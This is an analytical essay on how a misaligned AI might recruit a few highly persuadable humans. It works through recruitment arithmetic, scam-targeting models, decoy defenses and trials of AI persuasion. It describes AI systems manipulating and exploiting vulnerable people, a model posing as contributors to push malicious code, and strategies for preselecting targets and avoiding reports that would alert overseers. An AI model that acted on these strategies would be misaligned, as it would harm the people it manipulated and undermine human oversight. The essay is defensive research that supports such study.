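# Recruiting the most persuadable few: how differences in susceptibility bear on defenses against a misaligned AI

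## What is the argument that a few recruits would be enough?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. Such a system might need human helpers, and AI safety researchers have begun to study how it could recruit them through conversation. The argument is that an AI that needed only a handful of helpers could ignore the typical person and look for the most easily persuaded people in a very large population. Most work on AI persuasion instead measures how much an AI can influence the typical person.

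Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment. A doctor who talks a patient into giving up smoking persuades him, while a swindler who talks someone out of his savings both persuades and manipulates him. Researchers use these words differently. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, use "persuasion" only for communication that misleads or manipulates. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, use "manipulation" as the wider term and include bribery and blackmail in it. The broad sense of persuasion suits the argument about recruits because a person who helps for money can be as useful to the AI as one who helps from conviction.

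A recruit is a person who acts for the AI, whether or not they know it. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a knowing recruit, an employee who comes to believe that the AI deserves its freedom and takes its side inside the company in good faith. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical unknowing recruit, a busy politician whose AI assistant has been right many times before. The assistant falsely reports that a longtime adviser is working against the politician. If the politician drops the adviser, the politician has unknowingly done what the AI wanted.

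Levy and colleagues describe a real attempt at recruitment in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 posed as ordinary contributors to an open-source software project and pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. People noticed, and the attempt failed. If it had succeeded, the maintainer would have been an unknowing recruit. But the case lacks the step on which the argument about recruits depends, because the AI went straight to someone who could accept the code instead of searching many people for one who was easy to persuade.

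### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Some plans that would serve a misaligned AI need only a few human helpers.
2. The AI can reach very many people.
3. People differ widely in susceptibility, meaning how likely a given person is to do what a given persuader asks, in a given situation.
4. Some highly susceptible people are well placed, or can lead the AI to others who are. A well-placed person is someone whose job, access or influence would make their help matter to the plan.
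5. Common defenses mainly lower the average person's susceptibility.

The conclusion is that those defenses may not stop the recruitment of a few.

No source discussed here contains the whole argument. Several include one or two of its premises, usually in support of a different conclusion.

### What helpers could supply, and how many it would take

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots become as dexterous and as common as humans, an AI that had escaped control would rely on humans to act in the physical world, and on human industry for energy and hardware. Human helpers could also own property and sign contracts for the AI, giving it a legal standing it lacks. An employee has access to systems and the authority to approve changes to them. A government that would dismiss a claim from an AI may listen when a respected official repeats it.

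A single person can provide much of this. Levy and colleagues wrote five scenarios set inside leading AI companies, each of which depends on one person: a chief executive, a research director, an engineer, a lead security engineer or a security analyst. Eight researchers rated the scenarios, and the median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of the five. They disagreed sharply over which scenario was the most dangerous. Those who gave low estimates focused on practical barriers, such as getting past monitoring and sustaining a long campaign. Those who gave high estimates tended to assume that the AI had already overcome them.

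*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 post from the same online debate, argues that because individual dictators have taken over states, an AI could pick "a portfolio of human proxies" and help them do the same. The post also argues that an AI could raise a very large following, but questions whether it would need one at the start, since the head of a single AI company could give it influence over software that runs almost everywhere. A commenter suggested that five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted one another through a shared AI, would be a serious force. Nobody in that discussion offers evidence for how many recruits would be enough, and the post's author expects that a superintelligent AI would have quicker paths to power anyway.

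*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another forum post, argues that a few recruits would not be enough. It considers an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but cannot yet seize infrastructure without risking detection and shutdown. If that AI won over a small circle at its own company, the company might split unless all the major figures were won over at nearly the same time. Legislators, the public or a hostile state could still have the AI switched off. If it recruited a small band of fanatics instead, the rest of society could discredit them. The AI would therefore build a mass movement. This is a good objection to any plan that leaves the AI exposed for years, which is the only case the post covers, since it assumes slow technical progress and something close to a single dominant AI. The objection is weaker against a plan that an insider could complete with one quick act. The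 number of such acts depends on how institutions divide authority, for instance on whether an important change needs one signature or three.

### Reach, and the differences between people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is also the clearest source for the premise about reach. It says that an AI that controlled a leading AI company would have access to almost a billion people through the company's chat products. The post argues that an AI could try many possible proxies and focus its support on those who made progress.

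Even with an audience of a billion, a persuader can draw recruits only from a smaller pool, the people it can reach and whose help would be useful. Dassanayake and colleagues, for example, consider only an AI that a company uses internally, where the pool is the company's staff. Approaching more people also gives more people the chance to raise the alarm. The outcome therefore depends on the conversion rate, which is the share of people approached who become recruits, and on the report rate, which is the chance that a person who is approached and refuses tells someone able to respond. The records of cults, fraudsters and other mass recruiters are the best available guide to how low a conversion rate can be and still produce a following.

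The premise that people differ in how easily they are persuaded has the widest support, and even sceptics grant it. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post by a writer for the prediction-market site Manifold, states that "Some people are dramatically easier to persuade than others." The writer promised to try very hard to settle a play-money market as "no", and users of the site had a month to persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". The writer would initially have put the users' chances at about 20 percent, but gave in after many personal appeals and some $4,000 in pledges to charity. A commenter answered that neither he nor anyone he knew who might run such an experiment would have yielded to those offers. The exchange illustrates the premise, but one volunteer and one confident commenter are weak evidence for it.

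According to the same post, it is easy to get someone to scroll for a few seconds longer, harder to get them to hand over confidential information, and harder still to get them to betray their family or commit a crime. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion on the page of the user trevor1, a commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could change most people's deepest values with a short run of messages, though it might manage this with "a subsection of highly suggestible people". The commenter expected that an AI could sell him a $50 product but could never get him to attack someone he loved. Susceptibility therefore depends on the request as well as the person, so the tail, meaning the small share of a population with the highest susceptibility, may contain different people for each request.

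*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites firmer findings from a neighboring field. In one study, using social media more was linked to better mood in some teenagers and worse mood in others, and for some there was little or no link. Statisticians call such variation heterogeneity, meaning that the same treatment changes some people more than others. The study was about mood, and it did not establish cause. Experiments that record how individuals respond to AI persuasion, and data on the chatbot users most affected by their conversations, bear on the premise more directly.

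### Whether the persuadable are well placed

Dassanayake and colleagues come closest to stating the fourth premise. They write that leading AI companies attract very ambitious people, and that "a small fraction of these individuals" might compromise security for extreme personal gain. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further and predicts that the heads of AI companies would be much easier to win over than most people, because the job attracts people who expect AI to turn out well and because they are fond of what they have built. Neither source has data on this. A commenter on the post thought, by contrast, that the young technical professionals who would be most useful to an AI seemed unusually resistant to growing attached to one.

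The premise about placement also limits how much reach helps. If a plan needs someone in a role that only ten people hold, a billion other conversations help only if one of them leads to the ten. That is why the placement premise also includes people who can lead to others. Another commenter under the post raised the possibility of a persuader that first wins over a charismatic person and then relies on that person's charm. Studies of insiders who turned on their employers, and tests of how staff respond to deceptive messages, can show whether people with useful access are as persuadable as everyone else.

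### Defenses and averages

No author in this debate states the fifth premise outright. The nearest support is Li and colleagues' warning that "an average can conceal a harmed subgroup", but they were writing about the safety of long-term AI use in general and did not discuss recruitment.

Researchers usually judge a protection by its average effect, the difference in mean outcome between people who received it and people who did not. A warning on every chatbot conversation is an average-case defense, meaning one designed for everyone and judged by its effect on the mean. Suppose such a warning made ninety-nine people in a hundred much harder to persuade and did nothing for the hundredth. Its average effect would be large, but it would hardly hinder an AI looking for one person in a hundred. A tail-targeted defense would instead direct protection at the people judged most susceptible.

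Only trials that report results for the most persuadable participants can show whether real warnings and training courses fail in this way. The premise also leaves out some defenses. Dassanayake and colleagues propose monitoring conversations between an AI and a company's employees to flag attempts at manipulation early. Such a monitor looks for the attempt itself, so it could catch an attempt on a very gullible employee as readily as one on a wary employee.

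### A few recruits or millions of voters

Many discussions of AI persuasion are about influence on a large scale rather than the recruitment of a few people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the risk as "large-scale shifts in public or agent attitudes". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, leave persuading the mass public to social scientists.

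Swaying an election and recruiting a few helpers call for different measurements. An election depends on vote totals, and every ballot counts equally. In a country with ten million voters, an AI that changed two votes in every hundred would move 200,000 votes, which could decide a close race. An AI that won over only two of the ten million would have no visible effect on the result, and its campaign would look like a complete failure in an opinion survey. But the campaign would have succeeded if the AI's plan needed only two helpers and these were the right kind.

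Recruits may also be asked to do more than voters. Changing one's vote is lawful, private and requires almost no sacrifice, while a recruit may have to break a rule or risk a career. Success in persuading voters is therefore weak evidence that an AI could find recruits, but concluding from small average effects on voters that it could find none would be just as hasty.

### Does the argument need superhuman persuasion?

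*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that an AI that gave excellent advice for years would earn the trust of nearly everyone, and could then mislead most people about matters they had no special reason to check. Such an AI would not need to search for susceptible people. The post assumes that AIs outperform humans at every remote job and that there are no countermeasures. Under those conditions the typical person is at risk too, so differences in susceptibility matter much less.

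Sceptics think that persuasion of this strength may not exist. They point out that no politician has clearly risen to power again and again in different settings, and that the famous ones may simply have suited their moment. Selling takes some skill, but once salespeople have basic skills, their success depends mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts.

This is a serious reason to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything, but the argument about recruits does not require that ability. Finding the right audience and making many attempts is a way to search for the most persuadable people, and an AI that can hold a great many conversations at once is well equipped to do this with only ordinary persuasive skill. Another objection is that strong persuasion of individuals is unreliable because most people are far less susceptible than a few, but this difference in susceptibility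 is also the premise of the argument about recruits. Unreliability would defeat an AI that had to win over one particular person. If any of several thousand people would serve, the AI can fail with nearly all of them and still succeed, provided that none of those who refuse exposes it.

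## How does the arithmetic of rare recruits work?

Whether an AI can find enough helpers depends on the size of the pool (N), the conversion rate (p), and the number of recruits the plan needs (k). The values used here only illustrate the argument.

### From a pool to a number of recruits

Suppose that the AI approaches everyone in the pool. The expected number of recruits is N × p, so a pool of 100 million people and a conversion rate of 1 in 100,000 give 1,000 expected recruits. This is an average, and a particular campaign could bring in more or fewer. If successes are rare and people decide independently of one another, the number of recruits closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard mathematical description of counts of rare events. With λ (lambda) standing for N × p, the chance of getting at least k recruits is

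P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Here e is about 2.718, and an exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 6. The part after the minus sign is the total chance of getting too few recruits, from zero up to k − 1. For a plan that needs three recruits, the sum in parentheses is 1 + λ + λ²/2.

The table applies the formula to three pools. In each, the plan needs three recruits, and the conversion rate is 1 in 100,000 until a defense cuts it by 90 percent.

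| Pool | Expected recruits | Chance of at least 3 | Expected recruits after the defense | Chance of at least 3 after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | almost 100% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.7% | 1 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 750 million |

In the largest pool, the defense prevents 90 percent of recruitments, or 900, but this makes no practical difference because the AI needs three recruits and still gets about 100. To bring the AI's chance of success there below 5 percent, a defense would have to prevent about 99.92 percent of recruitments. In the pool of a million, the same 90 percent cut turns near-certain success into probable failure. In the pool of 2,000, which could be the staff of one company, the AI would probably fail without any defense, since its chance of recruiting even one person is only about 2 percent.

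The argument about recruits therefore depends on how many people would be useful to the AI. If only insiders at one company would be useful, a conversion rate of 1 in 100,000 is far too low. To expect ten recruits from 2,000 insiders, the AI would have to win over 1 in 200 of them.

The number of recruits needed matters most when the AI can expect only a few. If it can expect one on average, it has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one but only a 26 percent chance of getting at least two, so requiring two people to approve an important act could help.

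Assuming that people decide independently can make a defense look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI finds a way around the defense that works on everyone. Its chance of success in the pool of a million is then about 17 percent instead of 8, and more than half of that risk comes from this shared failure.

The Poisson formula does not require people to be equally persuadable. If each person has a different chance of agreeing, λ is the sum of those chances, and the formula stays accurate as long as no one's chance is large. But the most persuadable people may have large chances. If ten people in a pool of a million are certain to agree and everyone else is certain to refuse, the average conversion rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the AI is certain to get exactly ten recruits.

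### Shifting the average and shifting the tail

A simple model shows when a defense that helps the average person also reduces the number of highly susceptible people. In this model, everyone has a susceptibility score for a particular request and agrees if their score exceeds a fixed threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of people within one standard deviation of the mean. If the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 32 people in a million exceed it.

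If a defense makes everyone less susceptible by half a standard deviation, the threshold rises to 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 3.4 people in a million then exceed it, roughly a ninth as many as before. The same shift has a proportionally much smaller effect on a request that half of all people would have agreed to, lowering the share who agree from 50 percent to 31 percent. A defense that affects everyone can therefore be very good at reducing the number of extreme cases, which fits the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's argument for prevention aimed at whole populations.

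The result reverses if the mean falls by half a standard deviation while the spread of scores grows by 25 percent. The threshold is still 4.5 of the old standard deviations above the new mean, but each new standard deviation is 1.25 times as large, so the distance is 4.5 / 1.25 = 3.6. About 159 people in a million now exceed the threshold, five times as many as before the defense. Comparing only average scores in a trial would not distinguish this defense from the one that moved everyone equally. Counting how many people agreed to the fifty-fifty request would hardly help, since the share would fall to 34 percent with this defense and 31 percent with the other.

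The same pattern appears in climate science. *Working Group I*, a report from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, notes that seemingly modest changes in the mean can make extremes surprisingly more or less frequent. Variable Variability (2013), a blog on climate data, describes a result by Katz and Brown that the more extreme the event, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the mean. The blog also cautions that the two changes are different kinds of quantities, and that a small change in variability may matter most only for very extreme events. In the bell-curve example, the spread has to grow by 12.5 percent to cancel the benefit of the lower mean at the threshold.

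The number of people above a fixed threshold can also rise only if the defense makes some people more susceptible, which might happen, for example, if a training course left them overconfident. The argument about recruits does not depend on the number rising. If the defense works on everyone except the people already above the threshold, average susceptibility still falls by almost exactly half a standard deviation, and the AI can still find 32 people in a million.

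The assumption of a bell curve is weakest in the tail, where the argument relies on it most. Bell curves arise when many small, independent influences add up, but the mathematics guarantees a close fit only for the curve as a whole. Even with 10,000 equal influences, the usual guarantee allows errors of several thousand people per million, while the tail in this example contains only 32 per million. Experiments can't help much, because a trial would need about 32,000 participants to include, on average, one person above the threshold.

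There are also two reasons to expect a longer tail. First, agreeing to an extreme request may require several things at once, such as being lonely, in debt and unusually trusting, and influences that multiply produce more extreme cases than influences that add. Second, a small group may differ from everyone else. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is in a personal crisis, and that the mean score in this group is 4. Half of the group then exceeds the threshold, which raises the tail from 32 people per million to about 82 but barely changes the population's average. A defense that lowers everyone's score by half a standard deviation now cuts the tail to about 34 per million, a factor of 2.4 instead of nine.

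### The risk that someone reports it

Both models leave out the people who refuse, some of whom will raise the alarm. Suppose that the AI approaches people one at a time and that a single report ends the campaign. Each approach can end in three ways. The person becomes a recruit, with probability p; refuses and reports the approach, with probability (1 − p) × r, where r is the report rate; or refuses and tells no one. A silent refusal leaves the AI where it was, so the outcome depends on whether a recruit or a report comes first. The chance that a recruit comes first is

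p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

If 1 person in 1,000 agrees and 1 in 100 of those who refuse reports the approach, the AI has about a 9 percent chance of gaining a recruit before the first report. At the conversion rate of 1 in 100,000 used for the three pools, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent. The campaign among 100 million people, which looked almost impossible to stop, would produce about a million reports along with its 1,000 recruits.

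If the AI can preselect promising people before it asks them for anything, and so raises the conversion rate to 0.05, its chance of gaining a recruit before the first report rises to 84 percent. For a plan that needs three recruits before the first report, the chance is about 59 percent with preselection and less than 0.1 percent without it. Preselection might also change the report rate, since isolated people may have nobody to tell.

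A single report will not always be enough to stop a campaign, however. If the authorities act only after ten reports, an AI with the lower conversion rate of 0.001 has a 61 percent chance of gaining a recruit before then. An AI could also hold many conversations at once. If it approached 1,000 people before anyone acted on a report, at the same conversion rate, it would have a 63 percent chance of gaining at least one recruit. It would also prompt about ten reports, though, and a recruit may be of little use once people know about the campaign.

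Recruits can also expose a plan. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models the chance that members of a conspiracy give it away, deliberately or by accident. From three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance program PRISM, Grimes estimated that each member has between about a 4 and a 250 in a million chance of leaking each year. At the highest rate, a group of 1,000 has about a 66 percent chance of exposure within five years, compared with about 0.4 percent for a group of three.

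These leak rates are probably too low for a small group of knowing recruits. Grimes chose figures to favor the conspirators, and counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM. If the true rate were 100 times the highest estimate, the group of three would have a 30 percent chance of exposure within five years. Needing only a few recruits still helps the AI a great deal, because a few are easier to find and less likely to talk.

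### Why scammers send implausible messages

Online fraudsters also search large populations for a few susceptible people, and they must decide whom to pursue. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) used a model of scammers' costs to explain why so many of them open with a story that most people recognize as a scam.

In the model, a fraction d of all users is viable, meaning that the scammer gains an amount G by pursuing them. Pursuing anyone else costs an amount C and brings in nothing. Herley calls these wasted attempts false positives. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

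d > C / (G + C)

If 1 percent of users are viable, meaning they would pay, a scammer who targets everyone breaks even only if a success is worth 99 times the cost of a failure. When viable users are too rare for him to break even this way, he has to choose targets by whatever signs of viability he can observe. A cutoff strict enough to exclude most of the people who wouldn't pay will also exclude many who would.

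In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can rank a viable user above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If 1 user in 10 is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches about 82 percent of the viable users. If only 1 in 100 is viable, it reaches 34 percent of them. A tenfold fall in the share of viable users therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold, and the number falls even more steeply at lower densities.

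Gullibility is hard to observe from a distance, so the scammer lets the recipients sort themselves. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes a lot of work. An outlandish story about a West African fortune puts off nearly everyone who would later have become suspicious, before the scammer has put any work into them. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but Herley argues that it would earn less, because the extra correspondence would cost more than the extra victims paid.

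Emails cataloged on a website about scams give this account some support. Herley found that 51 percent of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries. But the count doesn't measure profits, so it cannot show that implausible wording earns more than believable wording.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that scammers ration their effort. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on first contact and building trust. Operators judged each target's money, loneliness and skepticism in the early conversations, and dropped people who seemed unpromising. These scammers filtered people through conversation instead of an absurd opening message,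 but they too did it to save their effort for the most promising targets.

In Herley's model, preselection also reduces the number of potential recruits. Suppose an AI has the same 90 percent ability to tell people apart, and its conversion rate would be 0.001 if it approached everyone. It could raise the rate to 0.05 by approaching only those with the highest scores, but it would miss about four in five of the people who would have agreed. That would leave about 190 potential recruits in a pool of a million, but probably none in a pool of 2,000, where only two people would have agreed even if it had approached everyone.

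Herley doubted that anyone could build a very accurate filter for viable people when they are very rare, because training one takes many examples of them. Later experiments with language models weaken this objection somewhat. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a chatbot trained to win approval from simulated users. When only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and gave harmful advice only to them. But 2 percent is 2,000 times as common as 1 in 100,000, and the simulated users' background descriptions contained fairly clear hints.

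Models can also use such cues without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had them answer customers who mentioned a personal difficulty. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or money trouble to push the goal. Across the nine open-source models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying money was not an issue. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less often than those who claimed to be well informed, so seeming weak did not always make a customer more likely to be exploited. The customers' messages were scripted, so the study measured whom the models targeted, not whether anyone gave in.

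### When each conversation is cheap

Herley's explanation depends on the cost of talking to doubters. He notes that if an attempt costs nothing, or if the attacker values success without limit, the best strategy is to pursue everyone. In *LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted that chatbots would bring scammers close to this point. They argued that the work of persuading people had limited scams more than a shortage of replies had. A chatbot could do that work, and its subtler approach would also catch people who would never believe an email from a Nigerian prince.

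Estimates of the cost of automated scams have been low since at least 2024. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) put the average cost of a successful simulated phone scam below 75 cents. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that building an automated phishing system would take about $16,120 of work, and that the system could be profitable even against fairly small groups. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

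However, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labor still cost criminals less than AI models. The AI may have been more persuasive than people. In a week-long experiment, 46 percent of participants installed a harmless app when the AI asked them to, compared with 18 percent when a human partner asked, but only 22 people completed the study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the cost of distribution and the inherent difficulty of persuasion may limit the effects of AI-generated content. Distribution costs would matter little to an AI that already ran a popular chat product.

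Doubters can waste a scammer's time, and they can also report the scam. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* lists the risk of being reported among the downsides for a con artist. Herley left this risk out, arguing that internet criminals have little reason to fear arrest. The risk would be much greater for a misaligned AI, because one credible report could lead its developers to shut it down.

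The model can account for this if C includes both the effort of a conversation and the expected loss from exposure, which is the report rate multiplied by the damage a report would do. Suppose that conversation takes no effort, that 1 in 100 of those who refuse report the approach, and that a report does as much damage to the AI as a recruit is worth. Approaching everyone is then worthwhile only if more than about 1 percent of people would agree. If a report does ten times as much damage, the required share rises to about 9 percent. The risk of being reported therefore remains a reason to filter people even when conversation takes no effort. Herley's filter might no longer be suitable, though, because an outlandish message is easy to recognize and report.

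*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI scammers who cannot tell whether they are talking to a victim or to a decoy, an AI that poses as a victim to learn which bank accounts the scammers use. When the cost of each turn in the conversation fell to an eighth, the scammers stopped filtering out doubtful contacts and kept talking to them. Their average payoff per conversation rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points, but the share of decoys that learned an account rose from 22 to 32 percent, and the scammers ran out of accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying the average payoff by the number of conversations gives almost the same total in both cases, so the added exposure roughly canceled the gain from the lower cost per turn. The exact balance depends on values that Satyam and colleagues chose, including a supply of only 50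 accounts.

Herley also proposed decoys as a defense. Adding decoys that look like viable targets lowers the share of real ones, and scammers' returns fall faster than that share does. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, fraud stopped being profitable when decoys made up between 55 and 60 percent of contacts. The idea also works outside simulations, at least against human scammers. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system of AI decoys that held 2,638 real conversations with them.

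Far fewer decoys might be enough against an AI that a single report could stop. With preselection, the AI in the earlier example had an 84 percent chance of gaining a recruit before the first report. If 5 percent of the people it selected were decoys who always reported the approach, that chance would fall to about 45 percent. The decoys would have to pass the AI's selection, and Satyam and colleagues found that decoys' value depends heavily on how well they imitate real victims. As the simulated scammers became better at spotting decoys, the share of decoys that learned an account fell from 23 percent to 2 percent. When the decoys also became better at imitating victims, the share rose to 37 percent.

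## How much do people differ in experiments on AI persuasion?

The calculations above used made-up conversion rates. Evidence about real people comes mainly from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive AI (the treatment group) or not (the control group). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their average answers afterward is the effect of the conversation. Researchers have run such trials on tens of thousands of people. The trials measure average effects well, but they provide much less evidence about how much individuals differ, and almost none about the most persuadable person in 100,000.

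### Average effects in paid surveys

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted average agreement by 11.8 percentage points relative to the control group. In a follow-up a month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

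One version of the paper reports 76,977 participants, while another reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The lower figure matters when searching for rare individuals, because repeat conversations with the same person add responses without adding people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared newer models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations with AI systems, crowd workers, champion debaters or professional canvassers. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on average. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. In an experiment with real money, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. About ten months later, the AI's effect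 on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

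Recruitment requires people to act, but most trials measure only their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

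The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. This correlation is across combinations, not people, so it does not show whether the individuals whose opinions moved most were also the ones who signed. It is still a reason not to treat experiments on opinion change as measures of how well an AI can recruit people.

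### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these trials paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

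Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing as a conclusion about averages. Levy and colleagues had suggested that changing strongly held views might take many interactions over a long period, and here views changed very little over a long period. However, the number of arguments each person encountered depended on how often they raised the topic.

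Hidden persuasion is sometimes stronger. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a trial in which AI models steered shoppers toward sponsored products while concealing that they were doing so. Depending on the model, 28.7 to 50.6 percent of shoppers chose a sponsored product, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A shopper who wants a recommendation may have no firm view to defend, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against opinions people already held.

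The field experiment doesn't settle whether an AI could recruit a few people. Its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that imperceptible amount, or that one person in a hundred moved by 3.4 standard deviations and nobody else moved at all. The tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion suggests that willingness to have the open conversation is a large part of susceptibility. An AI looking for recruits could concentrate on the people who were willing.

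Evidence from outside experiments has a similar limit. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. If mass persuasion were common, people should have noticed it by now, but they could easily miss a handful of converts.

### Which groups moved more?

The simplest way to look for differences between people is to compare average effects between groups of participants. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) does this in detail for experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In each country, an AI argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. In the US, people who heard from opposite sides ended up 2.9 points further apart on average.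 In Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points.

The US effect differed somewhat by party. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward Harris, while Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points toward Trump.

Some differences between groups come from the measuring scale. Lin and colleagues also asked how likely people were to vote. Among Harris supporters who began below 100 percent, those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those who began at 100 percent, the difference was only 0.5 points. This second group could not go any higher on the scale, so the tenfold gap does not show that the first group was ten times as persuadable.

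The researchers used a causal forest to search many characteristics at once. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits participants by their characteristics to separate those with larger effects from those with smaller ones, then averages the results of many attempts. In Canada, the most important of 19 characteristics was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland it was age, and older people were persuaded less.

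The researchers labeled these analyses exploratory, meaning they had not committed to them before seeing the data. The Canadian analysis covered only the 766 people in the part of the experiment where the AI followed its standard strategy. The leading characteristic also differed between the two countries, so neither finding is firm.

Trust in AI appears again in Talk2AI, an Italian project in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people who reported larger changes of opinion tended to trust language models more. They also tended to be more agreeable, to be more extraverted and to enjoy effortful thinking more. This last finding is evidence against the idea that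 the people who think least are the easiest to persuade.

The design cannot support the word "only" in that title. Participants rated how much their own opinions had changed, and agreeable people may report a change out of politeness. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes no control group without AI conversations. It also reports that the models were instructed to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and stay on topic, and that the website encouraged participants to challenge the AI. A model with a goal of its own might affect different people.

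Larger trials found less variation. In their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 characteristics into 49 subgroups. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two characteristics clearly changed its size. It was larger among people who initially disagreed more with the position and among those who knew less about the issue. But this analysis measures the gap between AI and human persuaders, so a group that was exceptionally easy for both to persuade could still show an ordinary gap.

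In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This added only 0.43 percentage points to the average effect. If different people responded to very different arguments, the gain should have been much larger, so tailoring the message to the person seems to matter little. This comparison does not test whether some people are easier to persuade whatever the message, which matters because an AI seeking recruits can choose whom to approach as well as what to say.

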